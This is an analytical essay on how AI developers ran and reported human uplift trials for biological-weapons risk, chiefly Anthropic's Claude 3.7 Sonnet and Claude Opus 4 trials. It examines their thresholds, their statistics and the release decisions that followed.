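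On that reading, the two best-known companies to publish human comparisons in 2024 had not reported new ones for their newest models a year later. The indicator does not show whether they had run any privately. It also describes only mid-2025, so it is not evidence about the models that Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta released in 2026. Amazon was not on the list.

### Amazon's trials with novices

In January 2026, Amazon reported a much larger study by Nemesys Insights, with nearly 800 participants, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). Nemesys judged the model to be below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of radiological plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

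Amazon's trial had 800 participants, eight times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, but Amazon describes it in one paragraph and reports no scores. The company also wrote that the results for the other three domains confirmed that its existing safety systems were effective, which suggests that participants used a model with safeguards. If so, refusals could explain the low result in biology, as they could for LLM A in the RAND study.

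In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported in far more detail on a study in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans. They do not name the model. As in the Nova 2.0 Lite study, Nemesys Insights took part and radiological plans showed the clearest improvement. But the number of participants differs and neither paper connects the two studies, so the missing Nova 2.0 Lite figures cannot safely be filled in from Gupta's.

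The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course and had not finished a biology degree. The scenario gave them an agent, a target and a budget of $7,500, so the study did not test help with choosing any of these. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day | People in the biology study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with the model | 45 |
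| Control only | Plan with a search engine | Not present | 45 |
| Model only | Plan with the model | Not present | 49 |

The researchers used this design to measure what they called generative uplift and revisionist uplift. Generative uplift is whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. To measure it, they compared the 49 plans from the model-only group with the 90 plans that the other groups wrote on the first day. Revisionist uplift is whether the model helps people improve a plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

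The generative comparison, with groups of 49 and 90 people, had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, using a one-sided test at 5% before any correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's study, with groups of 25, had the same power only for a difference of about 0.70 standard deviations or more. The Bonferroni correction reduced the larger study's advantage.

The revisionist comparison has a flaw that more participants would not fix. People in the crossover group had a second day to think, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement may come from the extra time. This makes the biology result slightly more reassuring, since the study found no material uplift there even though its design favoured finding some.

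The decision rule, by contrast, made a finding of material uplift less likely, because a measure had to improve enough in both comparisons. A model that greatly helped people starting from scratch but didn't help people who already had a plan would not have met the rule, even though an attacker needs only one of the two kinds of help. Such a split is plausible, since Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

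The experts also rated the model's instruction, and in biology they judged 19% of the sampled material to be at the level of an expert teacher or better, above the researchers' 10% warning level. Yet the plans did not show material uplift. A study that assessed only the model's output, as the Nova Premier study did, would have looked more worrying than one that also compared people's work.

### Reflection's comparison of two models

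The company Reflection compared how much Beam, its first open-weight model, helps people with how much Kimi K3 does, rather than using the internet as the baseline. Kimi K3 is also open-weight, and anyone could already download it. The reasoning behind this "marginal risk" approach is that a new model adds little danger if an equally helpful one is already available.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education spent five hours writing a laboratory protocol with one of the two models and no other source. An expert marked the protocols against 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far through its sequence of steps a protocol got before it failed.

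The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 makes up about 85% of the Kimi K3 total. Without that person, the group's average falls to about 1.1. Only three participants scored above zero, two using Kimi K3 and one using Beam. If the choice of model made no difference, at least two of the three would still have been in the Kimi K3 group half the time.

Refusals could also explain part of the gap. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Reflection does not say that it removed Beam's refusals for the trial. Since users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, a low score that depends on refusals is weak evidence about what the model could do after release.

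The trial had no internet-only group, so it cannot support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. Nine of the ten novices who used Beam scored zero in the trial, even though Beam scored 61% on an automated benchmark about laboratory work with human pathogens. That was the highest score of 13 models, and 31% is above the median for expert biologists.

Comparing these trials requires care, partly because "novice" has no fixed meaning. Reflection recruited people with no scientific education, Amazon's biology participants had taken a relevant college course, and Meta's low-skill teams had no formal training. A model might help one of these groups but not another.

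| Developer | Document | Date | Participants | Outcome | Numbers published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | July 2024 | Teams of two, total not given | Expert scores for attack plans | No |
| OpenAI | *GPT-4o System Card* | August 2024 | Experts and novices, total not given | Pass rates for answers | In a chart only |
| Amazon | Krishna and colleagues, on Nova Premier | July 2025 | None | Expert scores for the model's answers | Yes |
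| OpenAI | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* | August 2025 | None | Automated grades for the models' answers | In a chart only |
| Amazon | Krishna and colleagues, on Nova 2.0 Lite | January 2026 | Nearly 800 | Verdict for each type of weapon | No scores |
| Amazon | Gupta and colleagues, model not named | July 2026 | 527 non-experts | Expert scores for attack plans | Yes |
| Reflection | *Beam Model Technical Report* | November 2026 | 20 novices | Rubric score for a protocol | Yes |

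## February 2025: The Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials score acquisition plans

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after two trials in which participants each wrote one end-to-end plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders of a whole plan can judge whether its steps fit together, which they could not do in OpenAI's trial, where participants answered five unconnected questions. RAND and Meta had scored whole plans before, but Anthropic published both its scores and the score at which it would call a model dangerous. Meta had published no scores, and RAND had set no such threshold.

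### Twelve hours and several versions of Claude

According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, participants had 12 hours over two days. That is more than twice the time OpenAI allowed, but far less than the 80 hours per person in the RAND study. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the model-assisted group also had Claude. Both groups could use any software but got no advice on how to use it, whereas OpenAI had trained all its participants to work with language models. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

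Anthropic ran one trial with participants from the company Sepal AI and the other with its own employees. It did not publish any group sizes or say whether it assigned people at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude.

Participants with model access used different models. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a blog post from the following month, says that the Sepal participants used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and describes only one of them as helpful-only. The employees used either another preview version or the public version of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This appears to conflict with the system card, which describes the model in the trials as having its safeguards removed. If some versions still refused requests, the scores understate what the model could have contributed.

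No participant used the version that Anthropic released. Instead, the company checked that the released version's results on automated tests fell within the range of earlier versions' results. That makes a large change in ability unlikely, but automated tests cannot show whether the released version would have helped people more.

The trials also tested only part of the risk that Anthropic wanted to rule out. The company's ASL-3 threshold includes help with creating, obtaining or deploying a weapon, but the trials covered only acquisition.

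### Scores and the uplift multiplier

Anthropic summarised the results with an uplift multiplier, the model-assisted group's mean score divided by the control group's:

uplift multiplier = mean score with the model ÷ mean score without it

| | Sepal participants | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, internet only | 24% ± 9% | 27% ± 9% |
| Mean score, internet and model | 50% ± 21% | 57% ± 20% |
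| Difference | 26 points | 30 points |
| Multiplier | 50 ÷ 24 = 2.08 | 57 ÷ 27 = 2.11 |

Both multipliers round to the 2.1× that Anthropic reported. The company compared each group with controls from the same pool. Dividing the employees' 57% by the Sepal controls' 24% would have given about 2.4×, but that figure would have mixed Claude's effect with any differences between employees and outsiders.

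The employees outscored the Sepal participants by 3 points without a model and by 7 points with one. The gap may have been wider with a model because people who work at Anthropic are better at using Claude. But the two pools also used different versions of Claude, and a few points could easily be luck in what Anthropic calls "small experiments".

Anthropic does not explain the figures after the ± signs, but they are most naturally read as standard deviations. If so, the scores were about twice as spread out with the model as without it. We would expect this if Claude roughly doubled everyone's score, because the differences between scores would double too. But it could equally mean that Claude helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all, which would make the highest scores more worrying. Telling which happened would require the individual scores, which Anthropic has not published.

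On the same reading, the gaps between the groups are about 1.6 standard deviations for Sepal and 1.9 for the employees. By the formula used above for OpenAI's trial, a trial with about five people per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting gaps that large. The formula is rough for such small groups, so the number of people needed would be slightly higher. So it is quite believable that Claude raised the scores, even if very few people took part, but the exact size of the multiplier is much less certain.

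Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in the trials as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on the market. This is mildly reassuring about the new release, since it suggests that the model added little to what people could already use. But it also suggests that the older model already provided similar uplift.

### The 80%, 5× and 2.8× thresholds

Anthropic judged the results by two measures, the average score of the people who had a model and the multiplier.

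| Measure | Threshold | Anthropic's interpretation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 80% | A sign of ASL-3 capability | 50% and 57% |
| Average score with the model | Below 50% | Several key steps are wrong | 50% and 57% |
| Uplift multiplier | 5× or more | Significant additional risk | About 2.1× |
| Uplift multiplier | 2.8× or less | Risk at an acceptable level | About 2.1× |

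The average score measures the quality of the plans, not how much the model contributed to them. If people could reach 80% with a search engine, a model-assisted group would pass that threshold even if the model added nothing. The multiplier measures the improvement, but it can be large when the plans are still bad. A rise from 2% to 10% is a fivefold improvement, but a plan that scores 10% is still hopeless, so it makes sense to use both measures.

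In these trials, the multiplier did more to support the release than the average scores did, because 2.1× is below 2.8×. Both averages were at least 50% but well short of 80%. For a long virology exercise that Claude did without a human participant, Anthropic treated any score between those two percentages as a reason for more evaluation, and Claude scored 69.7%. If we read the human trials the same way, the averages neither established ASL-3 capability nor ruled it out.

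The 2.8× limit was also the stricter of the two. With control scores of 24% and 27%, the model-assisted groups would have crossed it at averages of 67% and 76%, before they reached 80%. The 5× threshold could not have been reached, since it would have required scores above 100%.

Anthropic got the 5× and 2.8× figures from threat modelling, an attempt to estimate how attackers might proceed and how often they would succeed. It has not published the model behind them. In the simplest such model, the expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm that a success does. If AI makes each attempt 2.8 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the expected harm is also 2.8 times as high. Somebody then has to decide how large an increase is acceptable, and outsiders can't tell why Anthropic chose 2.8 rather than 2 or 4. The company also didn't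 explain what it would do with a result between 2.8× and 5×.

Anthropic describes the 80% threshold as pre-registered, but it attributes the multiplier thresholds to "further threat analysis" and gives no date for that work. If the analysis came after the scores, the company chose those thresholds already knowing whether the model would exceed them. This need not mean that anyone picked a convenient number, but pre-registration is supposed to prevent that situation.

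### A plan that scores 91% and still fails

One Anthropic employee scored 91%, above the 80% threshold and more than three times the average for employees in the control group. Yet Anthropic reported that no participant, with or without the model, "came up with a convincing plan without critical failures". A critical failure is an error that would by itself make the plan fail.

These two findings are compatible because a rubric adds up points, while a real attempt fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a rubric has 20 items worth 5% each. A plan that gets 18 right scores 90%, even if one of the two missing items is a step that everything else depends on, which would make the plan worthless. It would score the same if both missing items were details the attacker could look up later. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem by giving no points for later steps when a participant missed an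 earlier one. Anthropic does not mention a similar rule.

The chances of success also multiply across essential steps, as they do across the stages of an attack. A writer with an independent 90% chance of getting each of six steps right has a 53% chance of getting them all right.

Anthropic relied on this finding when it concluded that the total uplift was still limited. The finding is more directly relevant than the average scores because an attacker needs a plan that works, but it is weak evidence if the trial was small. If ten people had used the model and none had written a sound plan, the true success rate could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 20 people, it could be as high as 14%. Anthropic has not published the group sizes, so outsiders can't calculate the upper limit for this trial.

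A yes-or-no score also hides progress, because a plan with one fatal error counts the same as a plan with ten, even though the first needs only one correction to be sound. The experts Anthropic asked to probe the model were split in a similar way. Some thought it still made too many critical errors for anyone to succeed from beginning to end, while others pointed to clear improvements in its knowledge of parts of the process.

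### Whether the 2.8× limit was conservative

Anthropic used threat modelling to set the multiplier thresholds for a "real-world" uplift trial, then applied a similar threshold to written plans. It acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies, but used the threshold "in order to be conservative" when ruling out ASL-3.

The reasoning seems to be that doubling the quality of a plan matters less than doubling the chance of a real success, so a limit meant for real successes would be reached too early if applied to plans. This would be true if the multiplier is smaller in the laboratory than on paper, but it might not be.

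Suppose an attacker needs both a sound plan and the ability to carry it out. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 10% to 21% (2.1×), and one in twenty people with a sound plan can do the laboratory work, the overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1.05%, which is also 2.1×. The difficulty of the laboratory work makes success much rarer for everyone but doesn't change the ratio.

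The ratio changes only if the model also affects how well people carry out their plans. People who paste in text they don't understand may do worse in the laboratory than people who worked out the plan themselves. If only 3% of the model's users could carry out a sound plan, compared with 5% of people without the model, the multiplier in the example would fall to about 1.3×. But a model can also answer questions when an experiment goes wrong. If that help doubled its users' chance of carrying out the plan to 10%, the multiplier would rise to 4.2×, well over the limit.

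Another difficulty is that the trials measured average scores rather than the chance of producing a sound plan, and a ratio of scores can differ greatly from a ratio of successes. If a plan has two essential steps and the model makes each 2.1 times as likely to be right, a sound plan becomes 4.4 times as likely, and with three such steps, 9.3 times as likely. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model helps as much with the essential steps as with the rest. If it helped only with easy, inessential steps, scores could double while the chance of success stayed the same. The trials' success rates don't help to choose between these cases, because neither group produced a sound plan and the ratio of their success rates is therefore undefined.

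Anthropic writes that it measures success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. It does not state whether it blocked newer features, such as AI-written search answers, for the control participants, who used the internet. If they had such features, they may have scored higher than people would have in 2023, and the multiplier would be too low.

Anthropic intended the limit to be "conservative," but the published evidence does not show that it was. The company came close to conceding this elsewhere in the same document, where it wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some suspected that people overstate it as a barrier.

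### The ten-day delay and the release decision

A TIME cover story by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo (2026) describes how Anthropic responded to the results. In February 2025, five members of its frontier red team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities, were at a conference in Santa Clara, California. While there, they learned that a controlled trial had indicated that the upcoming model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They hurried back to a hotel room and spent hours going through the results, but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic then held back the release for ten days.

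Logan Graham, who leads the team, recalled the episode about a year later. The date, model and subject match the acquisition trials, though TIME does not identify the trial. The system card describes an unusually long review, which is consistent with a delay, though it does not mention one. Normally the red team writes a report on the model's capabilities, a second internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. This time the early results showed "complex patterns", and the two teams went through several rounds of criticism and revision.

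According to TIME, Anthropic waited until the team was certain, though the company's own conclusion was more guarded. It wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds and released it under ASL-2, the lower level of safeguards. But it acknowledged some uplift in the human trials and sped up its work on monitoring and automated filters.

This decision relied heavily on the human trials and expert red-teaming because several automated tests could no longer rule out risk. Claude had scored above the human baseline on a set of virology questions, and Anthropic had stopped counting a public benchmark of laboratory skills as evidence of safety because the model's scores were already too high. Claude was still below the threshold on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where it gave better answers than the experts to 17 and the threshold was 27.

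Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards.

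## May 2025: Claude Opus 4's 2.53× result and what a multiplier can show

Anthropic repeated the acquisition trial for its next models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and released both on 22 May 2025. People who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had treated anything up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk, but it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model.

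### The trial and its scores

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. Anthropic recruited them through two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor. The model-assisted groups used Claude without its safeguards and could turn on its research tools and extended thinking mode, in which it reasons longer before answering. Deloitte again graded the plans against a rubric.

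| Group | Mean score | Difference from control | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |

Dividing the rounded means gives 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures.

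The Sonnet 4 figure may be too low. Anthropic called it an initial result and said participants had used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

In May, Anthropic published the approximate group sizes, which it had not done in February. It still did not say whether it assigned participants to groups at random, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people who had access to Claude.

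### Why 2.53× did not rule out ASL-3

Opus 4's result was below the published threshold, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Being close matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needs them if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one.

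Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave Perrigo a similar explanation of the decision in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

This makes the 2.8× figure hard to interpret. If 2.53× is too close, the effective limit is lower than 2.8×, and Anthropic has not said where. The two verdicts show only that 1.70× was low enough and 2.53× was not.

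The trial was also only one reason for the safeguards, and perhaps not the main one. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice. The trial may have had more influence on whether Opus 4 could return to the lower level of safeguards, which Anthropic said was possible if later tests were reassuring, and on whether Sonnet 4 needed the higher level.

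Other evidence entered the decision alongside the trial:

| Evidence | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, done by the model alone | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | 27 of 33 answered as well as experts or better | 17 | 17 |
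| Three days of probing by Deloitte's specialists | None, a written judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the pathway | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

The most striking result is on the first virology task, where Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability. The company wrote only that the scores on the two tasks increased its concern. Both scores appear to count the best of five attempts, which would make them higher than the score from a typical single attempt. On the weapons questions, however, Opus 4 did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

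Some of the most worrying evidence came from outside testers, several of whom reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Deloitte's specialists still found critical errors, but Anthropic wrote only that these would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. In February it had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented success, without that qualification.

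These sources of evidence are less independent than they appear in the table. Deloitte graded the uplift trial, probed the models, wrote the 33 questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists were wrong about which steps are hardest for an attacker, the same mistake could affect all of these results.

Sonnet 4's results are less clear than its release under ASL-2 implies. It scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range that calls for more evaluation under Anthropic's own rule, but the company instead emphasised that the scores were below 80%. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that Anthropic had not explained which tests the Sonnet 4 decision depended on. He also rightly pointed out that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous, so the case for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 has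 to rest on its own scores. The best evidence for that case is its uplift result, although it comes from a less capable version of the model.

### A perfect score gives only 4×

The control group's score limits how high a multiplier can go. If plans cannot score more than 100%, then

highest possible multiplier = 100% ÷ control group's mean score

Because the control group averaged 25%, the multiplier could not have exceeded 4×, even if everyone who used Opus 4 had written a flawless plan. The trial therefore could not have reached the 5× that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. A 5× result is possible only if the control group averages 20% or less.

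Ho and Berg (2025) raised the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They calculated that 5× uplift would need a score of 125% and asked whether the scale might extend beyond 100%, since Anthropic had not specified its range. Stein-Perlman called the trial's thresholds "absurd".

The 5× figure makes more sense for the real-world trials that Anthropic originally had in mind. If 1% of unaided attackers would succeed and a model raised that to 5%, the multiplier would be 5×, and it could go much higher. The figure became impossible to reach when Anthropic applied it to rubric scores, because people with a search engine already get a quarter of the points, which limits the multiplier to 4×.

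The 2.8× threshold could also become unreachable. Reaching it in this trial required an average score of 70%, but if the control group averaged 36% or more, even perfect plans would fall short. Control scores could well rise that far as search engines add AI-written answers. A developer that kept the same threshold would then get a reassuring result for any model.

Anthropic gave a second way to reach the upper threshold, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without defining the term. It has at least three possible meanings:

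| Meaning of raw uplift | Opus 4's value | Average score needed to reach 0.8 | Multiplier at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the model | 0.63 | 80% | 3.2× |
| Mean score with the model minus control mean | 0.38 | 105% | 4.2× |
| That difference divided by the mean score with the model | 0.60 | 125% | 5× |

The first reading matches the 80% average score that Anthropic had registered in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it is the only one that a trial with this control group could reach. But "uplift" is an odd name for a score, since a score includes what people would have managed anyway. The second reading fits the word best, but this trial could not have reached it.

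Ho and Berg suggested the third reading, though they found it less natural than a plain difference. If the difference is 80% of the assisted score, the control score is the remaining 20%, so the assisted score is five times the control score. On this reading, 0.8 and 5× are the same threshold expressed in two ways. That would explain why Anthropic put them side by side, but it would also make both unreachable.

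On the first reading, Opus 4 was 17 points away from a result that Anthropic would have considered a significant additional risk, but on the other two, no model could have produced such a result in this trial.

### What nine people per group can show

Anthropic did not define the figures after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations, as they seem to be in the February results, readers can use them to estimate how precise the multiplier is.

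Suppose each group had nine people. The standard error of a mean, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. Here that is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. This is 17% of the control group's mean but only 7% of the Opus 4 group's mean. For a ratio, the relative errors of the two means combine approximately as

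relative error of the ratio = √(0.17² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.19

Statisticians usually calculate the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, because a ratio can be off by a factor in either direction. Here that factor is e^(1.96 × 0.19). Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by it gives a 95% interval from about 1.75 to 3.6. Groups of eight or ten would change these limits only slightly, but a method better suited to small samples would raise the upper limit to about 4.

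The interval lies well above 1, so Opus 4 almost certainly raised the scores. But the interval also includes 2.8, so the result could not show that Opus 4 was below the limit. If the true multiplier had been exactly 2.8×, a trial of this size would still have given 2.53× or less roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic was right not to treat the result as a pass.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives an interval from about 1.2 to 2.5, all of it below 2.8. By the standard of a non-inferiority trial, Sonnet 4 would have passed and Opus 4 would have failed. Anthropic reached the same conclusions, but it published no intervals and did not give this as its reason.

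Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points matters more when the mean is low. If one of the nine control participants had scored 22.5 points lower, the control mean would have dropped from 25% to 22.5% and the multiplier would have risen to 2.8×. The Opus 4 group would have needed 63 more points in total to raise the multiplier by the same amount. Both models were also compared with the same control group, so an unusually weak or strong one would have shifted both multipliers in the same direction.

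Other meanings of ± would change the interval a great deal:

| Meaning of the ± figures | 95% interval for Opus 4's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 1.75 to 3.6 |
| 95% confidence intervals for the means | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard errors | 0.8 to 7.5 |

The last meaning is unlikely. It would imply a standard deviation of 39 points among people who averaged 25%, which is possible only if nearly all of them scored close to 0% or 100%. Either of the first two is plausible, and Anthropic could have explained in one sentence which meaning it intended.

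A much larger trial could have brought the whole interval below 2.8×. If the means and standard deviations had stayed the same, it would have needed more than 100 people in each group. Amazon's trials have since shown that hundreds of people can take part in this kind of work.

### The updated rubric and the fall to 1.53×

In February, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised scores by about 2.1×. In the May card, Anthropic wrote that "Deloitte's updated rubric placed Sonnet 3.7's uplift at 1.53×". Deloitte had apparently marked the same plans again with the new rubric, and the multiplier fell by more than a quarter.

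Anthropic did not publish the new mean scores or describe what Deloitte had changed, and very different changes could have produced the same ratio. In February, the Sepal participants had averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it. If the new rubric had added 25 points to everyone's score through easy items, the averages would have been 49% and 75%, a ratio of 1.53, with Claude's users still 26 points ahead. The ratio would have been the same if the rubric had lowered only the Claude users' average, from 50% to about 37%.

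The second explanation looks more likely. The control group in the May trial averaged 25%, close to the February control groups' 24% and 27%, so the new rubric does not seem to have made points much easier to get. Deloitte may have found that the old rubric gave too much credit for the orderly detail that language models readily supply. That would make the new rubric better and the lower figure more accurate. But the May participants were different people, and without the regraded scores this is a guess.

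Anthropic kept the 2.8× threshold when the rubric changed, but a threshold for rubric scores has a fixed meaning only while the rubric stays the same. If the old rubric had inflated Opus 4's result in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the multiplier would have been about 3.5×, well above the threshold, with an average score of about 87%. The old rubric might not have had the same effect on Opus 4's plans, so this isn't an estimate of what Deloitte would have found. But regrading changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier by far more than the difference between 2.53× and 2.8×.

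The rubric change also affects how fast the models seem to be improving. On the updated rubric, the multipliers are 1.53× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4, which supports Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was a clear step up. Because one rubric covers all three models, this is a better comparison than the February figure against the May one, which suggests a modest rise from 2.1× to 2.53×. The regrading made Opus 4 look more alarming beside its predecessor, which is some evidence that the company wasn't choosing rubrics to get reassuring results.

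The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the 33 weapons questions. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than experts on 17 of them, but the May card reports 18 for the same model. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. People also graded the uplift trial by hand, but Anthropic gave no similar warning about it.

### Ratio, difference and plans without critical failures

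The multiplier is only one way to summarise these scores.

| Summary | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the control mean | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Difference from the control mean | 17 points | 38 points |
| Share of the control group's missing points that the model made up | 23% | 51% |
| Plans without critical failures | None | None |

The ratio of the two groups' scores fits easily into simple models of risk, but it is sensitive to the control group's score and to any points that are easy to earn under the rubric. The difference between the scores is more stable, because adding the same number of points to everyone's score would not change it. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for Opus 4's difference runs from about 26 to 50 points.

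The spread of the scores also suggests that a difference describes the result better than a ratio. If Opus 4 had multiplied everyone's score by about 2.5, the standard deviation should have grown from 13 points to about 33. It stayed at 13, as we would expect if the model added a similar number of points to each plan. This is only a hint, because the 100% limit may have squeezed the highest scores together. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, the spread roughly doubled along with the mean, which fits a ratio better.

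A difference is harder to connect to risk, since nobody has published an argument for why 38 points should be acceptable or unacceptable. The third row of the table has the same weakness, but it is a useful check on the impression the ratio gives. People with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people with the internet alone, but they missed about half as many points (37 out of 100, compared with 75). If a single error can make a plan fail, the points people missed may matter more than the points they scored.

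The share of plans without critical failures is the measure closest to what an attacker needs, but it was zero in every group, so it can't distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 or from a search engine. With nine people per group, the true rate in any of them could still be as high as 28%.

Counting the failures in each plan is more informative. Anthropic's card charts them, and Anthropic wrote in a September 2025 post that people with the Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group. The extra points alone could have come from harmless additions, but if serious errors also became rarer, at least part of the higher score reflects better plans.

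### Epoch AI's criticism and Anthropic's reply

Some readers thought Anthropic was overstating the danger. The Stack, a technology news site, concluded from the system card that the risks "remain low" and suggested a cynic might suspect marketing. That suspicion is hard to disprove, but Anthropic also added filters that can block legitimate users. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic had kept the safeguards narrow because it did not want to affect its customers.

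Ho and Berg made a more detailed criticism in June 2025 for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They examined the biological tests of eight developers and found that most descriptions gave too little detail for outsiders to know what the tests measured. Anthropic had disclosed the most, with ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4, but readers still had to take its results largely on trust. They added that any developer has an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay.

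The second criticism was that the tests missed the physical obstacles that sceptics care about most, such as manual skill in the laboratory and access to a suitable laboratory and its equipment. The acquisition plans may have covered how to get these things, but it is much easier to describe how to get a laboratory than to get one.

Ho and Berg only partly agreed with the sceptics. They noted that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

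The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different burdens of proof. Weak tests can't show that a model is either dangerous or safe, and Anthropic's policy requires evidence that it is safe. But if poor evidence is enough to justify safeguards, a developer with no trial would have even stronger reason to add them, so the trial wasn't needed to justify safeguards. It was useful because it distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Without it, the case for giving Sonnet 4 lighter safeguards would have been weaker.

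Anthropic's September post, addressed to an imagined sceptic, responded to some of these points. Anthropic argued that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck, whereas a good model can sort through the information and troubleshoot. It also argued that cheaper materials and equipment had lowered some of the practical barriers. It cited its own small laboratory pilot on manual skill and promised a larger study.

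The post presented the acquisition trials as an update to RAND's study, which had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. Anthropic attributed the change in results to better models. That probably explains much of it, but the studies also differed in how much time participants had and whether the models refused questions.

Anthropic wrote that the trials demonstrated the "underlying plausibility" of a model helping a non-expert more than the internet would, which is a weaker claim than critics sometimes suppose it made. It described the subject as one of low probabilities and high stakes, and said the size of the risk was debated inside the company. The post did not answer the complaint about opacity, because it charted the trial's results without defining the ± figures, explaining the thresholds or describing the change of rubric.

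### What secrecy about the rubric costs

There are good reasons to keep the rubric secret. An attacker with a mediocre plan could use a list of everything a sound plan must contain, with points for each item and the fatal errors marked, to find out what was missing. Publishing the rubric might also spoil the test, because it could end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic also withheld its threat models, to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely.

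But without the rubric, readers can't tell whether 63% describes a plan that is nearly sound or one that is excellent on the easy parts and hopeless on the hard ones. They also can't judge whether Deloitte's changes were improvements, and researchers can't run the same test on another company's model. Ho and Berg pointed out that outsiders could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of roughly similar ability, would have performed in Anthropic's trial.

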